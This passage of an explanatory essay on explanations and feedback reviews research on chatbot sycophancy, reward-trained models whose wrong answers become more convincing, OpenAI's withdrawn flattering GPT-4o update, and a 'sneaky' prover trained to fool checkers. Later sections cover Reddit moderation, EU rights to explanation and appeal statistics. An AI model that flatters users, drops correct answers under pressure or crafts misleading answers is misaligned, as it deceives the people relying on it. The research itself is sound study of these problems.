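| Reading, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers' accuracy barely improved. After the first kind of training, readers misjudged 58.5% of the answers, more than they would have by guessing at random.

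Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes switched from supporting one choice to supporting the other, which revealed its mistakes. Training made the arguments more consistent and the invented evidence, including made-up statistics, more believable. This removed the kind of warning that had helped Kim and colleagues' participants. Training also made the programs harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

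Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the problem came from rewarding approval rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The programming result is less direct evidence about human approval, because the training rewarded passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The researchers chose this reward after a pilot study in which evaluators often relied on a few simple tests of their own. They later found that it agreed with their evaluators' judgements almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other. Both models were small by current standards, and evaluators had only three minutes to check a long passage. Readers with an hour would probably have caught more mistakes, though people who rate a chatbot's answer rarely spend that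 long on it.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too quick to tell users what they wanted to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

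OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

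Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But it did well on the company's standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and finished releasing the update on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

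User approval therefore influenced the model's training and then helped justify its release. Testing whether people like a model can't reveal that it has become sycophantic. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releasing a model, and to block a release over it even when user ratings are good.

This account comes from the company itself, which calls its findings an early assessment. The company does not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem that signal caused.

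### Sycophancy in 2026

Chatbots still take the user's side more often than people do. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article, describes a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues that compared 11 models with human advisers. In 39% of cases, the human advisers told the person seeking advice that they had acted rightly. The models did so 49 percentage points more often. In an experiment with 2,405 participants, those who talked to a flattering AI became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted it more and were more eager to use it again.

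Another Korean article, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), describes a study in which Braden Hall and William Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot. People liked the chatbot more when it agreed with them than when it challenged them, but those who were challenged felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies. A chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effects as the agreeable one.

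Ratings seem a natural explanation for why language models go along with users' assumptions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that if raters favour answers that accept the user's assumptions, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training then amplifies the language model's tendency to agree.

Other recent work finds that this account is incomplete. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for the bias in three collections of human preferences. They scored how much each answer validated the user. The more validating answer was preferred more often than the less validating one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this difference came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When users made false moral or interpersonal claims,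 the difference was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, but −2.3 in a collection from annotators in five countries.

A weak preference can still matter, because training can turn a slight advantage into a strong habit, as it did with styles A and B. But the contrast between collections suggests that the preference depends on whom developers ask and how they ask. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that, without further training, giving 14 models a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

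Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models. After learning to imitate good answers, but before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. However, these models learned from fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers, whereas OpenAI added a continuing stream of users' ratings. Also, a model that learns by imitating older models' answers may pick up a habit that those models got from human approval.

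### Giving in when the user objects

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. They gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions. When a question came with a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even models that had only learned to predict text leaned towards B, and they leaned further if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger.

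The other kind appeared when the user objected after the model had answered. When told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models with only the initial training mostly kept their correct answers. Every version with further training gave them up more often. When the objection named a wrong alternative, these versions switched to it between 61% and 100% of the time, and most gave up the answers they had been surest of nearly as readily as the rest. Yao and colleagues call this compliance because a model weighing evidence would be harder to sway when it had more reason to be sure.

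Preference training was not always the cause here either. In one family of models, the version trained only to imitate good answers gave in most, and preference training reduced the problem. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that models with only the initial training often abandoned correct answers. But their simulated users went on to offer arguments and citations, whereas Yao's gave no reason.

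Compliance is a serious problem for explanation as a dialogue because Walton's examination stage assumes that a listener can test an explainer by questioning it. If a model drops even correct answers whenever a user doubts them, the change is weak evidence that an answer was wrong, and a user who wanted to check a correct answer may end up misinformed. The evidence for compliance comes mainly from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answering with a single letter, so models that reason before they reply may behave differently.

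### Training answers to be checkable

One remedy is to reward explanations in which mistakes are easier to find. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a large model to solve school mathematics problems and a smaller one to judge the solutions. They rewarded the large model in its "helpful" role for solutions that were correct and convinced the judge, and in its "sneaky" role for solutions that were wrong but convincing. They then trained the judge on both kinds, using the known answers, and repeated the process.

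Over the training rounds, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions, even though the only judge used in training was a model. They became less accurate at checking the sneaky ones, so the training also produced a model that was better at fooling people.

The other drawback was lower accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues found that a model trained only to get the right answer became very accurate but wrote solutions that people found hard to check. Training for checkability kept the solutions clear but lost some of that accuracy, which they call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracy of 60% with the checkable method and 80% without it.

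Kim and Lee tried to make solutions easier to check without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One model solves the problem, and a second, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a weaker judge can check it. In their tests, the solver got 57.0% of problems right on its own and 56.9% with the translator, compared with 22.3% for their version of the older method. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

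They call a translation faithful if it reaches the same answer as the solver, which is a weaker requirement than matching the solver's reasoning. The translator could replace muddled reasoning that led to the right answer with tidy reasoning that the solver never used. This wouldn't matter to someone who only needs to know whether the answer is correct, but it might remove the faulty steps that someone would need to see to find out why the solver fails on certain problems.

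Both methods also need training problems with known answers, which are easier to find in school mathematics than for advice about a quarrel. For such advice, developers can instead tell the model not to agree automatically. Lee reports that this kind of instruction reduced responses endorsing delusions by 73.8% in a simulation at Georgia Tech. However, Hall and Hart's participants preferred the chatbot that agreed with them.

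### When feedback corrects and when it flatters

People sorting messages in EluciDebug could easily see whether one was about hockey, so their feedback was nearly always right. Readers in Wen's study often couldn't judge an argument in three minutes, and training on ratings like theirs rewarded answers that looked right. Giving raters more time, better evidence, or a chance to rate later should help. A cyclist who rates a mechanic's explanation in the shop judges how convincing it sounds, but a month later she also knows whether the chain still slips. Waiting helps less with personal advice, because someone who never apologised to a friend may not find out that they should have.

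The content of the feedback also matters. Removing a word from EluciDebug's list identifies a particular mistake, while a thumbs-down might mean that an answer was false, rude or merely unwelcome. EluciDebug's users could see what a correction did and undo it. A chatbot user's thumbs-up may slightly change the answers that millions of other people receive, but the user can't see the effect.

One of Kulesza and colleagues' principles is that a system should always honour its user's feedback. This makes sense for email, because people are entitled to decide where their own messages go. It would be dangerous in a program that judges whether a mole is cancerous. A patient's objection doesn't change the diagnosis, though a detail the patient adds might. If a loan applicant says the bank has her income wrong, the bank should check the figure, which is part of what a formal appeal is for. If she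 says only that the refusal is unfair, a chatbot trained to please her might agree at once, but the bank's decision would stay the same.

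## What Reddit users do after being told why a post was removed

Reddit users whose posts are removed by a moderator, like the refused loan applicant, get any explanation only after the decision. But they can post again the next day, and researchers can see whether they do and whether the new post is removed too. This lets researchers study what very large numbers of people do after an explanation, instead of asking how they feel about it.

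Reddit has more than a million communities, called subreddits, each with its own volunteer moderators and often its own rules. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, say that moderators remove about a fifth of all posts. Neither the site nor most communities automatically tell users when their posts are removed. Users can still see a removed post on their own profile page, so they may not realise it is gone until they look for it on the community's front page.

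Moderators can explain a removal by commenting publicly under the post, attaching a short label to it or sending the author a private message. They can also set up a program such as AutoModerator to comment whenever a post breaks a particular rule. Public comments show the reason and which account gave it. Private messages don't appear in this kind of data, so their recipients look like people who got no explanation.

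### Explained and silent removals

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to examine how removal explanations related to users' later behavior. In regression models that accounted for other recorded differences, users who received explanations had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators were not significantly better than those from bots at preventing later removals.

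Users who received explanations also posted less afterwards, according to a summary of these results in *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2024). This seems to conflict with a companion survey, in which Jhaver, Appling and colleagues asked 907 users about a removal a few hours after it happened. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to say they would post again. Overall, 37% did not understand why their post was removed, 29% expressed some frustration, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate.

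The findings may conflict partly because people whose posts are removed silently may not notice and so keep posting. An explanation tells them about the removal as well as the reason for it, and learning of the removal could itself discourage them. Everyone in the survey knew about the removal by the time they answered, so the survey comes closer to isolating the effect of the reason. But it measured intentions, and people who already accept a decision may be more likely to say that someone explained it.

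Fewer removals are a better sign of understanding than a good rating, because the author has to apply the rule to a new post. But removals may also fall because an author who learns which word triggered a bot spells it differently next time and goes on breaking the rule.

### Who gets an explanation

Moderators choose whom to explain to, which is a more serious problem for the comparison. In a 2019 thread about the paper on the discussion site MetaFilter, a moderator of two large subreddits said they had become much more selective about explaining removals, to save time and avoid abuse. Another moderator had stopped giving reasons after the first few removals because some people would argue about anything. A third commenter asked whether explanations change behaviour or whether moderators get good at spotting the cases that will go well.

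A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 100 newcomers and 100 troublemakers each have a post removed. Whatever they are told, 10% of the newcomers and 50% of the troublemakers will soon have another post removed. If moderators explain the removal to 80 newcomers and 20 troublemakers, the results are as follows.

| | Newcomers removed again | Troublemakers removed again | Total |
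|---|---|---|---|
| Explained | 8 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 18% |
| Not explained | 2 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 42% |

The explanations appear to have cut repeat removals by more than half, even though they had no effect. A regression that includes each author's past record would correct some of this error, but it can't account for anything a moderator noticed in a post's tone that nobody recorded.

Even if the benefit is real, it may not save moderators any work. One of the MetaFilter moderators interpreted it as a 20% fall in future removals if moderators explained every one. Someone who now removes 100 posts would then remove 80 but also write 80 explanations, which saves time only if an explanation takes less than a quarter as long as a removal. A bot can write one almost instantly, but a volunteer typing to an angry stranger can't. In Georgia Tech's *Cleaning Up the Community*, Jhaver asks whether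 it is fair to expect volunteers to write explanations.

### Learning from someone else's removal

A public explanation reaches the post's author and, usually, a larger number of bystanders. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha tested whether these bystanders learn from it. They collected 85.5 million posts from two large subreddits, r/AskReddit and r/science, covering December 2021 to December 2022, but their evidence about explanations comes from only 636 explanations from June 2022 and about 9,700 people who saw or probably saw them.

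The researchers had no record of what anyone read, so they counted people as bystanders if they had commented in a discussion that contained an explanation. They matched these bystanders with people who had similar histories and had posted elsewhere in the same subreddit, then compared how the two groups changed over the next six months.

Bystanders' posting rose relative to the comparison group, by about 0.45 posts a day on r/AskReddit and 0.025 on r/science. Comments also became a larger share of what they posted, by around 20 percentage points. Their rate of removed posts, the most direct measure of whether the explanations taught them the rules, did not change significantly in either community.

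Much of the rise in activity may come from how the researchers chose the groups. They identified bystanders by their comments in June 2022, so every bystander was active that month. Members of the comparison group only had to have posted at some point in the previous six months, and some may already have lost interest. Matching on average activity over those months would not fully remove this difference. Selecting people who had just commented also favours those who were going to comment more anyway. A fairer comparison group would be people who commented that same month in discussions where a moderator removed the post without explanation.

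Many bystanders may also have left before the explanation appeared, because the study counted commenters regardless of when they had commented. The researchers had hoped to compare human explainers with bots, but bots wrote every explanation on r/AskReddit and people wrote every one on r/science. Two other large subreddits they considered, r/politics and r/technology, gave no explanations.

In *Balancing Acts*, Shan and Qiu (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion about learning. They followed about 10,000 users in 40 subreddits through more than 99,000 posts, as Alsup (2026) reports in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, the University of Florida's announcement that May. After a removal, users broke fewer rules and their later posts received more upvotes from other users. The improvement was larger when users received explanations or guidelines, and also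 when they had seen other people's posts removed.

This contradicts the bystander result less directly than it seems to. In Shan and Qiu's study, seeing others' posts removed strengthened the effect of losing one's own. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha looked for an effect on people whether or not they had lost a post. People may pay little attention to the removal of a stranger's post until it helps them make sense of losing their own.

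Shan and Qiu used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. For example, if rule-breaking falls from 20% to 12% of posts among users who had a post removed, and from 20% to 17% among similar users who did not, the estimated effect is 8 − 3 = 5 percentage points. The method removes trends that both groups share, but a removal often follows an unusually bad post, and people tend to behave more normally afterward even if nobody intervenes.

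*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) studied r/changemyview, a subreddit for people who want others to challenge their opinions, where moderators removed 22,788 comments by hand between January 2015 and March 2018. Users' behaviour changed significantly in several ways after a removal. To separate the effect of the removal from the effect of having had a bad day, the researchers then looked at people who stayed active between breaking a rule and losing the comment. They found that removal reduced immediate rule-breaking, but found no evidence that it caused the other improvements. Shan and Qiu's main result is also about removal, and the extra benefit they found from explanations has the same weakness as the before-and-after comparison if moderators chose who received them.

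### Measuring withdrawal, resistance and compliance

The largest of these studies, *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), examined 11.8 million removal explanations that moderators and bots addressed to 9.3 million users between January 2021 and December 2025. Every user in the data received an explanation, so the study can't show what explaining adds to a removal. It could only compare different explainers, offences and styles of message.

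They scored each user from 0 to 1 on three outcomes. The first is withdrawal, which they call self-censorship. The withdrawal score is 1/(1 + e^(1.443(x + 1.846))), where *x* is the natural logarithm of the ratio of posts after the removal to posts before it, counting the removed post among those before. They set the score so that one half marks a fall in posting steeper than 95% of Reddit users show from month to month.

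Someone with ten posts before the explanation, including the removed one, scores 0.07 if they write ten more in the same length of time afterwards, 0.16 if they write five, and 0.66 if they write one. The score uses a logarithm, which is undefined for someone who never posts again. Average scores were also so low (between 0.08 and 0.15, depending on the offence) that the data can include few people with scores near 1. The measure may therefore have missed the people who withdrew most completely.

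The resistance score depends on *r*, the share of a user's later posts that moderators also acted on. The score is 0.5 when *r* is 0.5, and the curve is so steep that a user with two removals among ten later posts scores only 0.002. (The slope is 0.2 in the paper's formula and 20 in its text, but only 20 fits the published results.) The researchers found removals through the comments explaining them, so a later removal without an explanation would apparently not count.

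The compliance score is (1 − withdrawal score) × (1 − resistance score). It describes people who kept posting and weren't caught again very often, including those who understood the rule, those who evaded it, and those who never came close to breaking it again.

### Bots and people

Users who got messages from bots withdrew least and complied most. Compared with bot messages, the average withdrawal score was 0.072 higher after a message from a moderator's personal account and 0.085 higher after one from a "modteam" account, which moderators share. The second gap is nearly as large as the difference between a user who posts as much as before and one who posts half as much. Compliance was 0.045 lower with personal accounts and 0.078 lower with shared ones. Differences in resistance were statistically significant but meant little, because most people in every group scored close to zero.

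Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's message less personally, and that appealing to a shared account feels hopeless because no particular person is behind it. Both ideas are plausible, but the researchers did not ask users what they thought. The bots also dealt with different offences.

| | Bots | Shared accounts | Personal accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 10.16 million | 0.56 million | 1.07 million |
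| Account issues | 55% | 18% | 15% |
| Formatting or structure | 18% | 16% | 14% |
| Harmful or illegal content | 0.5% | 7% | 4% |

"Account issues" means the account was too new, was unverified or had too little karma, the score users earn from other people's votes. These users have done nothing wrong and can often fix the problem by waiting. New users may also be posting more each month anyway, and the withdrawal measure would count that increase as an effect of the bot.

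But the mix of offences can't fully explain either gap between bots and human accounts. Average withdrawal ranged from 0.081 for formatting problems to 0.145 for harmful content. If the explainer made no difference within each category, the mix could produce a gap of at most 0.064, and both gaps are larger. Zhou and colleagues also found that bots did better in every category, with a larger advantage for serious offences.

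Even within a category, people and bots may handle different cases. "Harmful or illegal content", for example, covers both copyright infringement and sexual material involving children. Bots find what their rules can detect, while moderators deal with whatever needs judgement or has already led to an argument. Communities that rely on bots may also differ in other ways. To separate these influences, researchers would need to compare bots and people applying the same rule in the same subreddit.

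The bots may have another advantage, largely unrelated to seeming impersonal. Their explanations may be more faithful to the real reason for removal, as well as easier to act on. A bot that removes a post because the account is two days old, and says so, is reporting the rule it applied. A moderator who dislikes a post for several reasons may instead cite the nearest rule on the list. The study doesn't test this, and its way of identifying bots is rough. It counts any account with "bot" or "auto" in its name, so it could count some human moderators as bots.

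### When a longer explanation backfires

Zhou and colleagues also tested how the wording of the messages related to what users did. They counted types of words and combined the counts into broader scores for features such as length or warmth. Longer, more elaborate messages and messages full of numbers were associated with more resistance, while a warm tone and language about causes were associated with less.

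The messages that did badly were long, but they did not necessarily give more reasons. In Tetlock's experiments, irrelevant facts similarly weakened people's conclusions, although the extra length of the Reddit messages may also have made them feel like lectures.

Longer messages were more strongly associated with resistance when the offence was more serious. If the figures are on a log-odds scale, as the paper's appendix implies, a one-point increase in the length score was associated with odds of resistance about 1.2 times as high for account issues, 2.2 times for low-quality content and 2.4 times for harmful or illegal content. The paper recommends short, friendly messages in serious cases and reasoned guidance in procedural ones. Messages with more connecting words, such as "and" or "because", were associated with less resistance to formatting rules but more resistance over account issues.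 A poster can fix a title's format immediately after reading the reasoning, but can't immediately fix an account that is too new or has too little karma.

The result for harmful content is less secure than the one for low-quality content. The p-value for length is .009 with harmful content and below .001 with low-quality content. The study ran 480 tests of whether the effect of wording depended on the offence, and 33 remained significant after a correction for running so many. If the researchers had applied the usual version of that correction to all 480 tests together, those 33 would need p-values below about .0034. The p-value of .009 is above that threshold, so the researchers must have corrected it within a smaller batch.

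Moderators may also write more when they expect trouble. A moderator might send three paragraphs quoting the rules to a user with a history of arguing, who then breaks them again. Longer explanations would then predict resistance without causing it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish causes, so "backfire" is too strong a word for the evidence.

### Looking for a randomised test

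A trial that randomly chose which users were told why their post was removed could settle much of this, but no such trial seems to have been published. The closest experiments test other things. Inverse describes one on r/science in which reminders of the community's rules changed how people behaved, but the reminders were general and didn't explain why a particular post was removed.

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, in which filtering offensive content did not change users' behaviour. It also describes a large trial on Twitter, in which asking people to reconsider an offensive reply made them less likely to send it and less likely to write offensive tweets later. These results suggest that speaking to the person who wrote a post may affect their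 behaviour more than hiding it. But Twitter users saw the message before any post had been removed, when they could still change their reply without admitting to a mistake.

A trial on Reddit would cost little because bots already send thousands of explanations a day. It could assign users whose posts are removed to receive no notice, a notice of the removal, or the same notice with a reason. Comparing the last two groups would show the effect of adding a reason, which none of the existing studies can show. About 3,600 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall in repeat removals from 30% to 27%. Where the law requires platforms to give reasons, the trial could instead compare a short reason with a long one, or the same message sent by a bot and by a named moderator.

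## Court cases and appeals in which people demand reasons

When a bank refuses a loan or an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment, the person affected may need the reason to object. Some laws require the decision-maker to give one. Courts then have to decide how much explanation the person can demand and whether the stated reason must be the real one.

### The ten-euro phone contract

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), CK went to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her how the assessment worked.

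CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when someone makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. Here the operator refused the contract and Dun & Bradstreet only supplied the score. But in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an opinion advising the court, Richard de la Tour (2024) cites a 2023 ruling about the credit agency SCHUFA. Under that ruling, producing a score is itself an automated decision of this kind if the business that receives it relies on it heavily.

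Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. It refused to say more, claiming a trade secret. In October 2019, an Austrian federal court found this information insufficient, but the company still added nothing. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, and sued again when the city replied that the company had already done enough.

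The explanation also contradicted the decision. The information CK received showed very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal found her unable to pay €10 a month. If both documents are what they appear to be, the "equal weighting" did not accurately explain why she lost the contract.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what information CK needed. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value (an age band, for instance). The expert said the company should also give CK scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. Richard de la Tour reports that the expert wanted at least 25 comparable cases and did not want them anonymised, so CK would have seen other people's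 credit records.

### What CK was entitled to hear

The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result. It argued mainly that the GDPR also gives them the right to state their view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons. The company must therefore explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She should be able to tell which of her data the company used and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them.

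The judges ruled that a company can't just hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The expert, by contrast, thought CK could understand her assessment only with the formula. The judges also ruled that a company can't claim its system is too complicated to explain. They suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much different personal data would have changed the result. They also said that Dun & Bradstreet must explain why the actual assessment differed from the result it had shown her.

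The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, at least on paper, but the court did less to let CK check it. The Vienna court had asked whether she must be able to tell if the explanation was accurate, and the answer it received does not guarantee her the formula or the comparison cases. CK noticed a problem because the company's account contradicted the refusal, but she could not have detected a false account that was consistent with it.

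The ruling on trade secrets partly fills this gap. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The judges held that EU law doesn't allow this, because a country can't decide the outcome of the weighing in advance.

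Someone independent can therefore compare the explanation with the formula. But as the Vienna court had already recognized, the person who wants to object may never see the details and has to rely on an official to spot what is wrong. That official must also be able to read a scoring formula, and the Vienna court had needed an expert for that.

The Court of Justice only interprets the law, so it sent CK's dispute back to Vienna, more than five years after an Austrian court first found that the company owed her an explanation. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long. The ruling also binds other courts in the EU that face the same question. Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about it.

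### A newer right with an uncertain start

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86*, gives people a further right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. They can request these from whoever used the system, such as a bank or an employer. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also applies when a person makes the decision based on the system's output. But it covers only "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III, and only decisions that significantly affect someone in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. AlgoSoc argues that the right may have limited practical effect because its scope is restricted and the GDPR already has an equivalent.

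The right in Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, as planned, though it is hard to be certain. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act and postponed most of the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cobalt lists recruitment and creditworthiness assessment among the uses affected. The postponed rules are the first three sections of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, under "Remedies" on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions.

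The right may do little for now. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so a bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list. The amendment also exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules start from the Act, unless their design later changes significantly. On a literal reading, a bank that installs a scoring program in 2027 and never redesigns it might never owe anyone an Article 86 explanation. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Until a court settles these points, a refused borrower is safer relying on the GDPR.

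### Reasons that come with the decision

CK had to ask for her explanation, but since the 1970s the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to send refused applicants specific reasons or tell them how to get them. Lenders normally have 30 days from receiving a completed application. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered, so it can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. This requirement is the American counterpart of the European court's "actually applied". If the lender used a credit report, another law entitles the applicant to the score, the main factors behind it and a free copy of the report, so that they can dispute mistakes. Congress put the duty to give specific reasons in the statute, so a regulator can't remove it by withdrawing guidance.

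These notices are short. The official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against them. For example, a notice can list "length of employment" without stating how long the applicant needed to have been employed.

The EU's Digital Services Act does something similar for online content, and has applied to platforms generally since February 2024. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must tell the user what it did, which facts and which law or rule it relied on, whether it used automated means, and how to object. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. After that, the user can go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions don't bind the platform, or to court.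 Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules.

### What would have changed the decision

The European judges suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a similar method in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Their method explains a decision by describing a change that would have reversed it. If the person can make that change, computer scientists call it recourse.

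Suppose a bank gives each loan applicant a score of

2 × income − 3 × debt + 2 × age + 3 × years in current job,

with income and debt in thousands of euros, and lends to anyone who scores at least 79. An applicant earns €24,000, owes €9,000, is 23 and has been in her job for two years. Her score is 48 − 27 + 46 + 6 = 73, so she is six points short. To compare changes in different units, the bank divides each by how much that factor typically varies among applicants.

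| Change that would add six points | Typical variation | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Three years older | 15 years | 0.20 |
| €3,000 more income | €10,000 | 0.30 |
| €2,000 less debt | €5,000 | 0.40 |
| Two more years in the job | 5 years | 0.40 |

A program that looks for the smallest single change would tell her that the bank would have accepted her at 26. This is true, but she can't make herself older. It is also misleading about how long she would have to wait. Her age and her time in the job both increase each year, adding five points, so she would qualify in about 15 months if nothing else changed.

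In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu proposed searching only among changes a person can make. For this applicant, that leaves income and debt. But if she moves to a job that pays €3,000 more, she gains six points for income and loses six for time in her job, and the bank refuses her again. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera argued in 2021 that advice about what to change has to take account of what else the change will cause, which a scoring formula doesn't show.

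An American-style notice could also leave out her best option. The official commentary allows, for example, comparing her points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose those people earn €26,000, owe €10,000, are 27 and have been in their jobs for a year. She is eight points behind them on age and four on income, but ahead on debt. The notice would list age and income, but not the €2,000 of debt she might be able to pay off by the summer.

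Telling an applicant that her age counted against her doesn't help her pass next time, but it does help her contest the decision. She may think it unfair for the bank to count her age so heavily, and an explanation limited to changes she can make would hide that it did. People who want to pass next time need different information from people who think the rule is wrong, which is one reason to let them ask further questions. Even an applicant who is told to pay off a debt may be refused again if the bank doesn't commit to its threshold, because it may raise the threshold while she is paying.

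### How often people challenge decisions, and how often they win

Few people appeal, but those who do often succeed. KFF, an American health research organisation, analysed official data on Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans use for their public health insurance. In 2023, insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed. About 300,000 appeals therefore succeeded, and more than 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged.

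YouTube reported an even lower appeal rate for the second quarter of 2020, when uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of video removals. The pandemic had kept many human reviewers away from work, so the company relied more on automated removal and accepted that it would make more mistakes. YouTube reversed about half of the appealed removals, compared with a quarter in the previous three months.

The European Commission reports that by early 2026 users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems under the Digital Services Act, and that platforms reversed nearly 30% of them. Independent dispute bodies handled more than 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

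People choose which decisions to appeal, so we can't conclude that insurers are wrong four times out of five or platforms about a third of the time. If a share *e* of refusals are wrong, and people appeal a proportion *p* of the wrong ones and *q* of the right ones, then the share of appealed refusals that are wrong is ep/(ep + (1 − e)q). This equals *e* only if people appeal both kinds at the same rate.

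Suppose 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, and people appeal 40% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. That gives 20 appeals against wrong decisions and 19 against right ones. A perfect reviewer would reverse 51% of the appealed decisions, although only 5% of all the refusals were wrong. The reversal rate can also be lower than the error rate. If 300 of the refusals are wrong, but most of the people they hurt are too ill or discouraged to appeal, there might be 3 appeals against wrong decisions and 21 against right ones. The reviewer would then reverse 12.5% of the appealed decisions, although 30% of all the refusals were wrong.

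American health insurance offers a rare chance to compare appealed refusals with a random sample. The inspector general of the US health department found that Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 75% of appealed refusals from 2014 to 2016, when people appealed only about 1% of all refusals. For a later report, the inspectors reviewed a random sample of 250 refusals to approve treatment in advance, all from one week in June 2019. They estimated that 13% of such refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules and should have been approved. The two reports cover different years and somewhat different refusals, but those differences are unlikely to account for the gap between 75% and 13%.

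Reversals differ from errors in other ways. An insurer may reverse a refusal that was reasonable on the evidence it had, because the doctor has since sent a missing test result. A reviewer may also uphold a bad decision. People rarely appeal mistakes in their favour, so appeals reveal almost nothing about loans or treatments that a company wrongly approved. A sudden change in the reversal rate is more informative than the rate itself, as when YouTube's rate doubled after it changed how it removed videos.

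### Speaking up for oneself

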